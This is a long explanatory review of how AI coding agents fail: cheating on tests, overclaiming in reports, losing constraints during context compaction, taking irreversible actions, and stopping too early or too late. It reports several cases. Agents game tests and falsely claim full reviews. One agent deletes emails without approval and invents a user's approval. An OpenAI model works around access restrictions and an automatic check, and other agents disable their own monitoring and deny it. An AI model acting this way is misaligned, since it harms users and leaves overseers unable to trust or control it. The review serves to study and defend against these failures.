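The UK's AI Security Institute ran five models on security exercises in which the model must find a secret string hidden in a computer system. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the tests, reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and that Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on similar tasks. Without an instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but legitimately solved only 26.1%. Many had looked up published solutions. A team that chose a model by its pass rate would have considerably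 overestimated its ability to solve problems with no published answer.

### Reports that the trajectory does not support

An agent can also do honest but incomplete work and describe it as complete. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or decide whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files fitted into each model's context window, and nothing obstructed the work. A program then used the tool calls to check which files the agent had opened. The standard was lenient, since seeing a single line unique to a file counted as opening it.

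In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. Smyth and colleagues then had a language model judge what the agent reported about the unopened files. The table gives percentages for selected models, and the last three columns cover only the incomplete reviews.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Falsely claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0 | 24.5 | 1.9 | 73.6 |
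| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 5.1 | 37.3 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.0 | 24.4 | 65.9 | 9.8 |
| All 12 models | 32.1 | 19.6 | 27.5 | 52.8 |

Agents' claims of full coverage were unreliable. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409. Even if they claimed full coverage in all 366 complete runs, only 47% of such claims would have been true.

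Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the material, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything. In the release check, an unread file could contain a reason to stop the release.

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from recorded conversations between developers and coding agents doing real work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after a user objected, 69.3% overstated the success of the task.

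In one conversation, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other programs query them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code split its database commands into chunks and discarded any that began with a comment, which all of them did. The agent had made a real change and misjudged it, so this looks more like an honest mistake than an attempt to deceive. But it had not run anything that justified the word "ensures", and the user had to find that out by restarting the server. On average, sorting out a disputed claim took 4.3 more turns from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

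### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

The same model that did the work writes the agent's closing report, and the basic harness accepts the report without comparing it with the trajectory. Questioning the model afterwards only produces more unchecked text. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models the UK institute tested would not admit to cheating when asked. The institute adds that cheating does not show a humanlike intent to deceive, but someone deciding whether to deploy a patch faces the same practical problem with or without that intent.

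An agent's admission of a gap is still useful evidence, because the agent has little reason to report a gap that doesn't exist. A denial, or a report that mentions no problem, is much weaker evidence.

Detailed reports can contain errors that are easy to miss. When peralice skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. On closer inspection, the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, so the code did something different from what the model had described.

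Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal a shortcut that the final report omits. But training can make it less revealing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

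*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% drop was in the frequency of words associated with hacking. Over the same period, features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks grew at that rate, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only the words associated with hacking would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

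The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But there is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, because they stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning. Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That keeps the reasoning more useful as a warning, but a model can still cheat without mentioning it there.

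### Protecting the tests and rerunning them

The simplest protection is to stop the agent from changing the tests used to score it. Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only and restored the originals before scoring. This worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, and agents kept their ability to solve ordinary tasks. It doesn't prevent cheating like the red-mug function, which leaves the test file unchanged. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then solved fewer legitimate tasks because they could no longer learn from test failures.

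A team can let the agent read the project's tests but hide a few other checks from it. For the shop, one hidden test that searches for plates would expose the special case. When a task requires changes to existing tests, a person should review them separately from the rest of the patch.

A continuous integration service can rerun the tests on a clean copy of the submitted code. This catches an agent that never ran the tests, or that edited the code after running them. It can't catch a trick that works every time, and it doesn't show how the agent reached the result. The answers that models looked up in Kouremetis's exercises were correct, so only an audit of the trajectories could distinguish them from real solutions.

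### Letting the agent say that a task is impossible

An agent that can finish only by passing a test has no honest way to finish when the test is wrong. Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by submitting the phrase `flag_for_human_intervention`. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option slightly reduced success on ordinary tasks, presumably because agents sometimes gave up on solvable ones. On a live system, the reduction in cheating is usually worth that small loss.

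Instructions alone are less dependable. On the conflicting puzzles, telling GPT-5 to stop at a flawed test instead of forcing the code to pass reduced cheating from 92% to 1%. On the more realistic SWE-bench tasks, a similar change of wording reduced it only from 66% to 54%. Kouremetis found that increasingly stern warnings lowered the average rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the 22 models cheated more when warned. An instruction not to cheat is quick to write and worth including, but it isn't reliable enough to serve as a safeguard.

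### Reports with the evidence attached

To make a report checkable, the harness can require a command and its output for every claim:

```text
Claim:   Sorting by price works for all products
Command: pytest tests/test_sort.py
Output:  1 passed
Version: 3f9c2e1 (identical to the submitted code)
```

The developer can now see that one test is weak evidence for "all products". The harness should fill in the last three lines from its own log, because a model can get them wrong. Evidence for a claim about a running service has to come from that service. In the database case, listing the tables after a restart would have shown immediately that the repair had failed.

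A second model can do much of the comparing. Yang and colleagues built a detector that splits a report into claims and looks for support for each in the trajectory. On 419 of the reports they had sampled, the detector achieved a macro-F1 score of 93.1%, about 13 points more than the same model, GPT-6 Astra, when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Macro-F1 averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports and penalises both misses and false alarms. The result may slightly overstate the detector's advantage, since the same researchers devised the categories that guide it and labelled the reports. They did not test whether agents make fewer unfaithful claims when they must cite evidence.

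Smyth and colleagues determined which files an agent had opened without using a model. A harness could automatically add the number of files opened to every review, so that "I reviewed the whole repository" appears next to "31 of 48 files opened". This count is still needed when an agent delegates the reading to other agents. When Smyth and colleagues required delegation, coverage improved, but a large majority of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

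## Keeping track of a task over long runs

A coding agent can follow an instruction for two hours and then break it because the instruction is no longer in the text the model receives. On a production system, that instruction may be to leave a database alone until the nightly export has finished.

### What happens when the context window fills up

In compaction, the harness condenses a conversation that is nearing the limit of the context window. Usually the harness pauses the task, has the model summarise the work so far, discards the old conversation and continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the summary leaves out does not reach the model in later steps.

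Most harnesses compact the context when the window is 90% to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). One reason to compact sooner is that models become less accurate as the context grows, even when it still contains every relevant fact. *Slipstream* (2026) discusses this effect as "context rot".

Harnesses differ in what they keep word for word. The harness in *RECAP* (2026) prompts for "a handoff summary for another agent" and keeps the original request and the most recent step alongside it. In Salle and colleagues' setup, the summary also replaces the original request, so a rule in that request survives only if the summary repeats it. A milder method clears old tool results but leaves a note of which tool the model called, so the model can call it again if needed.

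Files carry much of the state forward. The edited code is still on disk after a compaction, and an agent can also keep notes there. For the search repair, they might look like this:

```text
Goal:   stop the crash on empty searches
Rules:  do not restart the database before the midnight export ends
Done:   reproduced the crash; fixed app/cli.py; all 16 tests pass
Next:   release to 1% of traffic and watch the crash count
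```

Even a simple progress counter may help an agent keep track of a long task. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, explicit counters seemed to keep agents on course through long loops, but the agents tended to forget closing steps that had no counter.

Salle and colleagues measured how compaction affects the quality of agents' work. Their agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs from scratch and trained small language models, with compaction forced at settings between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed, even though GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest setting and two at the highest. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38. Saving the whole conversation to a file that the agent could consult later worked no better than an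 ordinary summary for any model.

The study covered only a few tasks, but it makes sense that the newer models coped, because the goal never changed and the agents could reread their own files to check their progress. A rule about how to do the work, however, often exists only in the conversation.

### One summary that loses a constraint

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked such a rule through a compaction in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 messages and asked it to review them all and suggest which to delete. The request included the words "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a working delete tool and the harness required no approval, so this instruction was the only safeguard against premature deletions.

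Before the compaction, the agent followed its instructions, listing the messages page by page and deleting none. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary. In one session, this summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails and omitted the instruction to wait. A scripted user message then told the agent to continue, without approving any deletion, and the agent deleted ten emails. This was a reasonable choice given the text the model had, which described a deletion task and included a user's request to continue.

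Wang and colleagues ran 100 continuations after compaction, and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the constraint against doing so. The 30% rate is a rough estimate because the continuations started from only 20 different summaries, five of which had kept the constraint.

Repeating the lost constraint in the first message after the compaction reduced the number of cases from 30 to 13. In one of the remaining cases, the model wrote what looked like the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

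The same thing could happen to an agent that reviews a company's old customer records. If the summary changes "list the records we could delete" to "delete old records", the next "please continue" is enough for the agent to start deleting them.

### Which instructions disappear

Summaries are more likely to omit what an agent should leave alone than what it should build. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints that developers had stated before a compaction in 44 real Claude Code sessions. The next summary lost 19% of them. It lost only 6.2% of feature descriptions, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of exclusions such as "don't touch X". Losing exclusions is risky on a live system because they are often there to prevent damage.

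Repeated compaction makes the problem worse. In the program-rebuilding task, the request contained three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 by the tenth, even though the model was explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so a rule that is lost once is unlikely to return.

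Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. These omissions can't explain why the cheating began, because Salle and colleagues found that it started before the first compaction. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include it in the summary.

Wang and colleagues got worse results. They tested six compaction methods on 126 constraints from real software issue reports, and no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Those methods relied on small open models or simple truncation, which probably explains much of the difference from the Claude Code sessions. Losing a constraint does not always lead to a violation, because the permitted action is often the one a model would choose anyway. After compaction, the model still chose the permitted action in 80% to 86% of test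 questions about these constraints, compared with 93% to 98% when the constraint was repeated just before the question.

A separate list of constraints is a better remedy than a longer summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each message from the user and copy any lasting instruction into a list, which the harness then attached to the summary. In three test settings, the list held 90% to 95% of the constraints, while ordinary summaries kept 1% to 12%. The share of test questions answered in line with the constraint rose from about 54% to at least 93%. But the small model reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a warning the agent found in a configuration file.

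A model can also become less likely to follow an instruction that is still in its context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), models read a list of formatting rules at the start of a scripted debugging session. Mistral Large 3 put the required incident number in every reply, but its compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. Perhaps this is because each reply repeats the incident number in the recent context, while nothing repeats the ban. Google's Gemma 4 31B followed both rules almost perfectly throughout, so the decline is not inevitable. The rules concerned only formatting, and a model may follow an instruction more reliably when it has obvious consequences.

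*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes the same problem, using the example of an instruction to run the tests after every edit. Its harness inserts a short reminder just before the decision it applies to, instead of resending all the instructions. For a live system, the equivalent would be to show the agent the user's exclusions before each change.

### Why 0.99 to the power 100 misleads

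A longer run also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$. For 100 steps at 99% accuracy,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so an agent that is almost always right would fail nearly two times in three. Its chance of success falls below half at 69 steps. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% would move that point to 693 steps, which is why a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks feasible.

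*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) lists three assumptions behind this calculation, none of which holds for real agents: accuracy is constant, steps are independent, and the agent never corrects itself.

Coding agents' errors come in clusters. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 trajectories with labelled mistakes. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one.

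Success can therefore fall faster or more slowly than the formula predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758 to the fourth power, or 33.0%, but the model completed 22.2%. Across all ten models in the study, however, the average fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula predicts a fall to 34% for a model that starts at 76.3%.

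For coding, the least realistic assumption is that agents never correct themselves. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 610 successful runs on terminal tasks, and in 71% of them the agent had recovered from at least one error. If $\epsilon$ is the chance of an error at each step and $r$ is the share of errors that the agent repairs, the chance of success becomes

$$\left(1 - \epsilon(1 - r)\right)^n$$

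*LH-Bench* (2026) provides one estimate of $r$. In 96 runs that turned screen designs into working code, agents recovered from 70.3% of 590 errors. With $\epsilon$ at 1% and $n$ at 100, that recovery rate raises the chance of success from 37% to 74%.

That estimate is probably too high for work in general, because most of the 590 errors were failed tool calls, which tend to produce a message. Agents recovered from more than 85% of errors when they got the kind of precise message a compiler gives, but from only 17% when they got an ambiguous configuration signal.

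Silent mistakes are much harder to repair. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) gave agents that operate desktop applications the unfinished work from their own failed runs, without telling them that anything was wrong. GPT 5.5 recovered 21.7% of these runs and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 23.7%. Poor high-level decisions typically had no visible effect for 17 steps, and 60% became visible only at the final step. Putting 21.7% into the formula gives a 46% chance of success over 100 steps. This estimate is too low for ordinary work, because the 21.7% comes only from runs that had already failed.

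Feedback from the environment can make up for much of what an agent overlooks. Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents missed their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Agents doing other work in a terminal usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. A production system gives a clear error message for some mistakes, such as one that causes a crash, but may give none for others, such as a wrong price.

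Zhao and colleagues give an example of how an unnoticed mistake grows. An agent ran a command to enter a project's directory. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong place and got its first error message at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository there. Checking the current directory after the command would have revealed the mistake twenty steps earlier.

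Agents often overlook evidence they already have. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of these runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Most of the runs involved answering questions rather than repairing software. But Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in terminal work, where agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones.

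### Why it still holds for irreversible mistakes

Repair can't help with a mistake that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent makes one irreversible mistake in every 1,000 steps, on average, and repairs all its other mistakes perfectly. Its chance of getting through 1,000 steps without permanent damage is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

which is the original result again, over a run ten times as long. Noticing the mistake immediately would not change the figure.

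Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their trajectories, and 75% of them were irreversible. Some occurred in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and completed the build by clearing the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks.

In another example, from Wang, Wen and colleagues, an agent needed to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, for the address of a code repository. It renamed its account on the company chat to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A harness could restore the agent's context to the point before the mistake, but that wouldn't change the account's name back.

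The risk of an irreversible mistake depends more on how many steps can do permanent damage than on how many steps the run has. If an investigation involves 1,000 read-only queries and two deletions, and each deletion has a 1% chance of removing the wrong thing, the chance of avoiding permanent damage is 0.99 squared, or about 98%. A long run need not be dangerous if the harness limits how many of its steps can delete, send or pay.

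### OpenAI's long-running model

Most of the agents described so far made mistakes while trying to follow their instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a more persistent model that also worked against restrictions. OpenAI had built it to work on its own for very long periods, and it had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

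Persistence is useful for problems such as proofs because the model can keep making new attempts over a long time, and a failed attempt harms nobody. When earlier models hit a technical restriction, they stopped and returned to the user, but this model often kept looking for another way to finish. OpenAI's staff discovered this behavior during limited internal use, after the usual tests had failed to reveal it.

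In one case, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the instructions in the contest's repository were to submit them as a public pull request on GitHub. The model followed the repository's instructions instead, spending an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access to publish its method. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries cited it.

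OpenAI does not say whether the model lost track of the instruction about Slack or gave it less weight than the repository's rules. Either way, the repository's rules had an advantage, because an agent can reread a file at any point, while a user's instruction may appear once, many hours earlier. A user who wants to override a project's usual procedure should probably say so explicitly and have the harness repeat the instruction.

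In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. An automatic check blocked its first attempt, so it changed its approach to avoid triggering the check. Each step could look acceptable alone, but the sequence was heading toward a result that nobody would have approved. A control that judges one action at a time cannot detect this. OpenAI concluded that a safeguard must also answer the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

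OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory as it grows and can pause the session until the user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no rates, and the model may not have attempted the same actions in every replay.

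OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It trained the model to remember them, and reports that it then "remained aligned through longer rollouts", meaning longer runs. This suggests that forgetting caused part of the unwanted behaviour, but how much is hard to tell because OpenAI published no figures for the training. Forgetting also can't explain the case of the private solutions, in which the model openly wrote that it was trying to get around the check.

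### Incidents outside the company and a cause still unsettled

Other incidents affected organizations outside OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and that the models involved communicated with one another during the attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

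OpenAI said that the October cases could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were only trying to finish their tasks and kept going when they should have stopped to ask. But OpenAI also admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. One of the two agents falsely denied what it had done, which over-persistence does not obviously explain. Better memory might not have helped, since an agent can remember an instruction perfectly and still read too much permission into it.

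## Stopping when the task is done

An agent that remembers its instructions perfectly still has to decide when it has carried them out. It submits a faulty patch if it stops too early, and if it continues too long, it spends money on unnecessary work and may break a correct patch.

### How a run ends

Most runs end when the model declares the task complete by replying without a tool call. The operator can also limit the number of turns or the money spent. In the agent loop that Anthropic documents for developers, a run that reaches the turn limit ends with an error and no closing report, whatever state the code is in.

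A separate check can also determine whether the task is done. Anthropic explains that with Claude Code's `/goal` command, the user sets a condition, and a model checks after each turn whether it holds. The agent has to continue until the condition holds or the checking model judges it impossible. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends measurable conditions, such as a number of passed tests, together with a limit such as "stop after 5 tries". The model that did the work then no longer decides whether it is finished, but if the condition relies on the agent's own tests, those tests can still pass when the code is wrong.

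### Producing a fix and recognising it

Benchmarks usually score only the final patch, so they don't show whether the agent had a correct patch much earlier. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the patch after every step and later ran the hidden tests on each distinct version. The agent never saw the results, so the measurement could not influence its decisions. If $F$ is the first step at which the patch passes the hidden tests and $S$ is the final step, then

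$$\text{termination lag} = S - F, \qquad \text{normalised lag} = \frac{S - F}{S}$$

Suppose two agents make the same correct edit at step 10. One submits it immediately, while the other first spends 40 more steps rerunning tests, reading related code and reviewing its changes. Both get the same benchmark score, but for the second agent $F = 10$ and $S = 50$, so the lag is 40 steps and the normalised lag is 40/50, or 80%.

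Cim and colleagues tested five models on SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, Multilingual (nine programming languages) and Pro (harder tasks). In the table, the lags are medians over solved runs, and the last two columns give shares of the runs that reached a correct patch.

| Model and benchmark | Lag (steps) | Normalised lag | First edit already correct | Correct patch lost by the end |
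|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 16 | 35% | 82% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 18 | 37% | 66% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 57 | 60% | 70% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 56 | 54% | 48% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 6 | 36% | 80% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Verified | 10 | 54% | – | – |

Agents that reached a correct patch often did so with their first edit to the source code. The share ranged from 38%, for Seed-OSS-36B on the hardest benchmark, to 82%. In the four settings with Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in solved runs came after the first correct patch. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both had a correct patch by about step 9, so they continued for relatively few steps after it, but those steps were still more than half of Haiku's work.

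Agents spent 48% to 63% of these later steps on verification, such as running tests or building the project, and another 15% to 29% on exploring the code. Each step adds to the cost of the run because the harness resends the growing conversation. *TurnCost* (2026) found that the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, while the size of the tool results accounted for 4%.

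In most settings, agents rarely made further edits to the source code, but in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 914 failed runs in which the agent had edited the right functions. In five of them, the agent had written a patch identical to the project's own fix and then destroyed it. All five patches passed the official tests when Kim and colleagues resubmitted them.

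### Whether the later steps are wasted

A perfect rule that stopped every run at step $F$ would save a third to a half of the work in solved runs without losing a single solution. But only the hidden tests reveal $F$, so this saving is an upper bound that no agent can be expected to reach.

The lag also counts checks only when they find nothing wrong. A test that exposes a faulty edit comes before $F$, so it doesn't count. The same test run after a correct edit does count, although the agent had the same reason to run it both times.

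Agents would have solved fewer tasks if they had submitted their first edit without checking it, according to a rough estimate based on figures from Cim and colleagues. Laguna-XS.2 solved 48% of the Multilingual tasks. Since 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch ended without one, about 52% of all runs reached one at some point. The first edit was correct in 48% of those runs, so submitting it would have solved about 25% of the tasks. For Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, the same calculation gives a fall from 44% to 36%. Some of the incorrect first edits were probably unfinished parts of a larger fix.

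On harder tasks, agents often stop too soon. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on sequences of 5 to 15 large requests, each building on the agent's own earlier code, with two to four hours per request. Only 12% of failed requests ran to within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the models, the median failed request used 24% to 37% of the available time. In 52% of failures, the agent reported the work as complete without mentioning any problem. In another 26%, it named failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway.

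One agent in this study got NaN ("not a number") where the documentation specified 0. It accepted the value because the inherited code also produced it, and stopped with more than three hours left. Making agents work longer might not help, since successful and failed attempts at the same request lasted about equally long. Successful agents differed from failed ones mainly in what they checked their work against. In a task on encrypted connections, one agent built an independent conformance test and fixed the bugs it found, while another tested only against a single existing program and failed.

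These results are compatible with long termination lags, because only runs that reach a correct patch have a lag. Agents can check too much after an easy fix and too little after a hard one because they can't reliably tell the two apart.

### Stopping when the agent's own tests pass

A practical rule has to use evidence that the agent can see. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, tested such rules on about 6,000 runs of eight open models, using tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They replayed the recorded commands, scored the intermediate patches with the hidden tests and added up the tokens used. A rule that only ends a run cannot change its earlier steps, so they could work out what each rule would have submitted without rerunning the model. Comparing a shortened run with its full version also removes most of the random variation. Detecting a change of two percentage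 points takes 56 tasks this way, compared with about 1,200 when the two versions come from separate runs.

Their main rule is to stop the agent once the project's tests have passed twice on the same patch. Suppose an agent fixes the search crash and the tests pass. It then tidies the code and the tests pass again, but the patch has changed, so the run continues. If the tests pass once more with no further change, the run ends and the patch is submitted. The second pass mostly shows that the agent has stopped editing, since repeating an identical test adds little evidence that the patch is right.

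Most of the experiments used the model Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness in which the agent acts by running shell commands. The agent's code passed the tests at some point in 60% of runs. After the first pass, the agent ran 18 more commands, which made up 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80% to 87% of those runs, it then submitted the patch it already had when the tests first passed.

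On 386 new runs, the two-pass rule cut the cost by 22.8% and the share of tasks solved by 1.0 percentage point. Yang and colleagues had decided beforehand to claim that quality was preserved only if they could rule out a loss of more than two points, and the result was too uncertain for that. The loss had appeared to be zero before they corrected a scoring error that omitted some of the agent's changes.

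The same rule had a larger effect in SWE-agent, a harness in which the same model works longer. It saved 54.2% of the cost but solved 2.8 points fewer tasks. The loss is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{loss} = r \times u \times \delta$$

Here $r$ is the share of runs that the rule stops, and $u$ is the share of those runs in which the agent would later have changed its patch. $\delta$ is the net share of those changes that turn a wrong patch into a correct one. In SWE-agent, the loss was 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08, or about 0.028. In mini-SWE-agent, the later changes were about as useful, but $u$ was only 0.10, so the loss across all runs was only 0.3 points.

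In SWE-agent, stopping at the first pass instead of the second would have lost 5.4 points. Between that pass and the end of the run, the agent turned 24 wrong patches into correct ones and broke 3 correct ones. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the later changes broke more patches than they repaired. Stopping at the first pass raised the share of tasks solved by 1.7 points and cut the cost by 19.0%. The project's tests almost never passed with several other models, so the rule hardly ever applied to them.

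About 30% of the runs that the rules stopped were false passes, meaning that the patch failed the hidden tests. These affected the benchmark score less than that rate suggests, because most of those agents would never have fixed the patch anyway. In mini-SWE-agent, 25% to 34% of the runs with a passing self-test had a wrong patch at that point, but only 2% to 6% reached a correct one later. A team that released the patches from stopped runs would still get a wrong one about 30% of the time.

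Asking the agent whether it was done did not work. When Yang and colleagues asked at the first passing test, it chose to submit in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although 61% to 72% of the patches it chose to keep working on were already correct. The table compares several alternatives for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent. The turn-limit and judge figures predate the scoring correction, so small differences mean little.

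| Method | Cost saved | Change in tasks solved (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn limit, submitting the current patch | 13–21% | as low as −4.3 |
| Stop at the first passing test | 24–31% | as low as −3.9 |
| Stop after two passes on one patch | 18–23% | −1.0 to −1.7 |
| Ask a fresh copy of the model to judge the patch | 14% | −0.5 |
| Train the model to imitate the two-pass rule | 30% | −1.2 |
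| Finish the run, then submit the last patch that passed | 0% | at most +0.4 |

### Budgets for tasks the agent can solve

A fixed limit is the simplest rule, but it stops a run whether or not the patch works. The turn limit in the table was set at the 75th percentile of run lengths, so it cuts off the longest quarter of runs. If the harness discards the patch when a run reaches the limit, the loss grows to between 8 and 16 points. A harness with a limit should therefore at least save the current patch.

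Limits can also stop agents that are about to succeed. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a limit of 60 turns cut off 112 runs on five tasks that the model, Kimi K3, could nearly always solve. With a limit of 120 turns, 108 of the 112 finished successfully. The lower limit mostly affected runs with brief task descriptions, which took more turns. Requests about live systems are often brief too, so a limit tuned on detailed benchmark tasks may be too tight for them.

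It helps to tell the agent how much of its budget is left. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) added a count of the commands used so far to every tool result, because agents without the count tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing.

No single turn limit suits every project. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TokenEconomizer* that failed runs on the graphics library Matplotlib took 45 turns and successful ones took 20. On the documentation tool Sphinx, failed runs took 36 turns and successful ones took 31, so a limit that caught the failures would also have stopped many successes. Repeated errors were not a clearer sign of failure, since 36 of 50 successful runs also hit the same error more than once.

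Their system therefore learns a budget for each project from past successful runs. When a run exceeds the budget or keeps hitting the same error, a model judges whether the agent is stuck. If so, the system first tells the agent to try another approach and usually ends the run only if the pattern returns. Together with two other measures, this reduced costs by 18.4% to 30.9% with about the same success rate, but it is unclear how much of the reduction came from stopping.

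### Predicting success or failure

Some stopping methods use a learned predictor to evaluate the patch or the run itself. In Guo, Xiao and colleagues' *EET* (2026), the agent receives a summary of a similar task it solved before. After each edit and each test, it estimates its confidence in the patch, and it stops when that confidence passes a threshold. If the agent produces several candidate patches, the system can also stop it from generating more. Costs fell by 19% to 55%, and the share of tasks solved fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. But the system found a chance to stop early in only about 11% of tasks, so the summaries probably account for part of the saving. An agent new to a company's codebase would not have summaries of earlier tasks there.

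Predicting failure early seems much harder. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 agent runs, which often included several attempts at the same task. They trained several predictors on the first 20,000 tokens of each run. Given one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, the predictors picked the successful one about half the time, no better than chance. They could identify hard tasks to some extent, but not attempts that were going badly.

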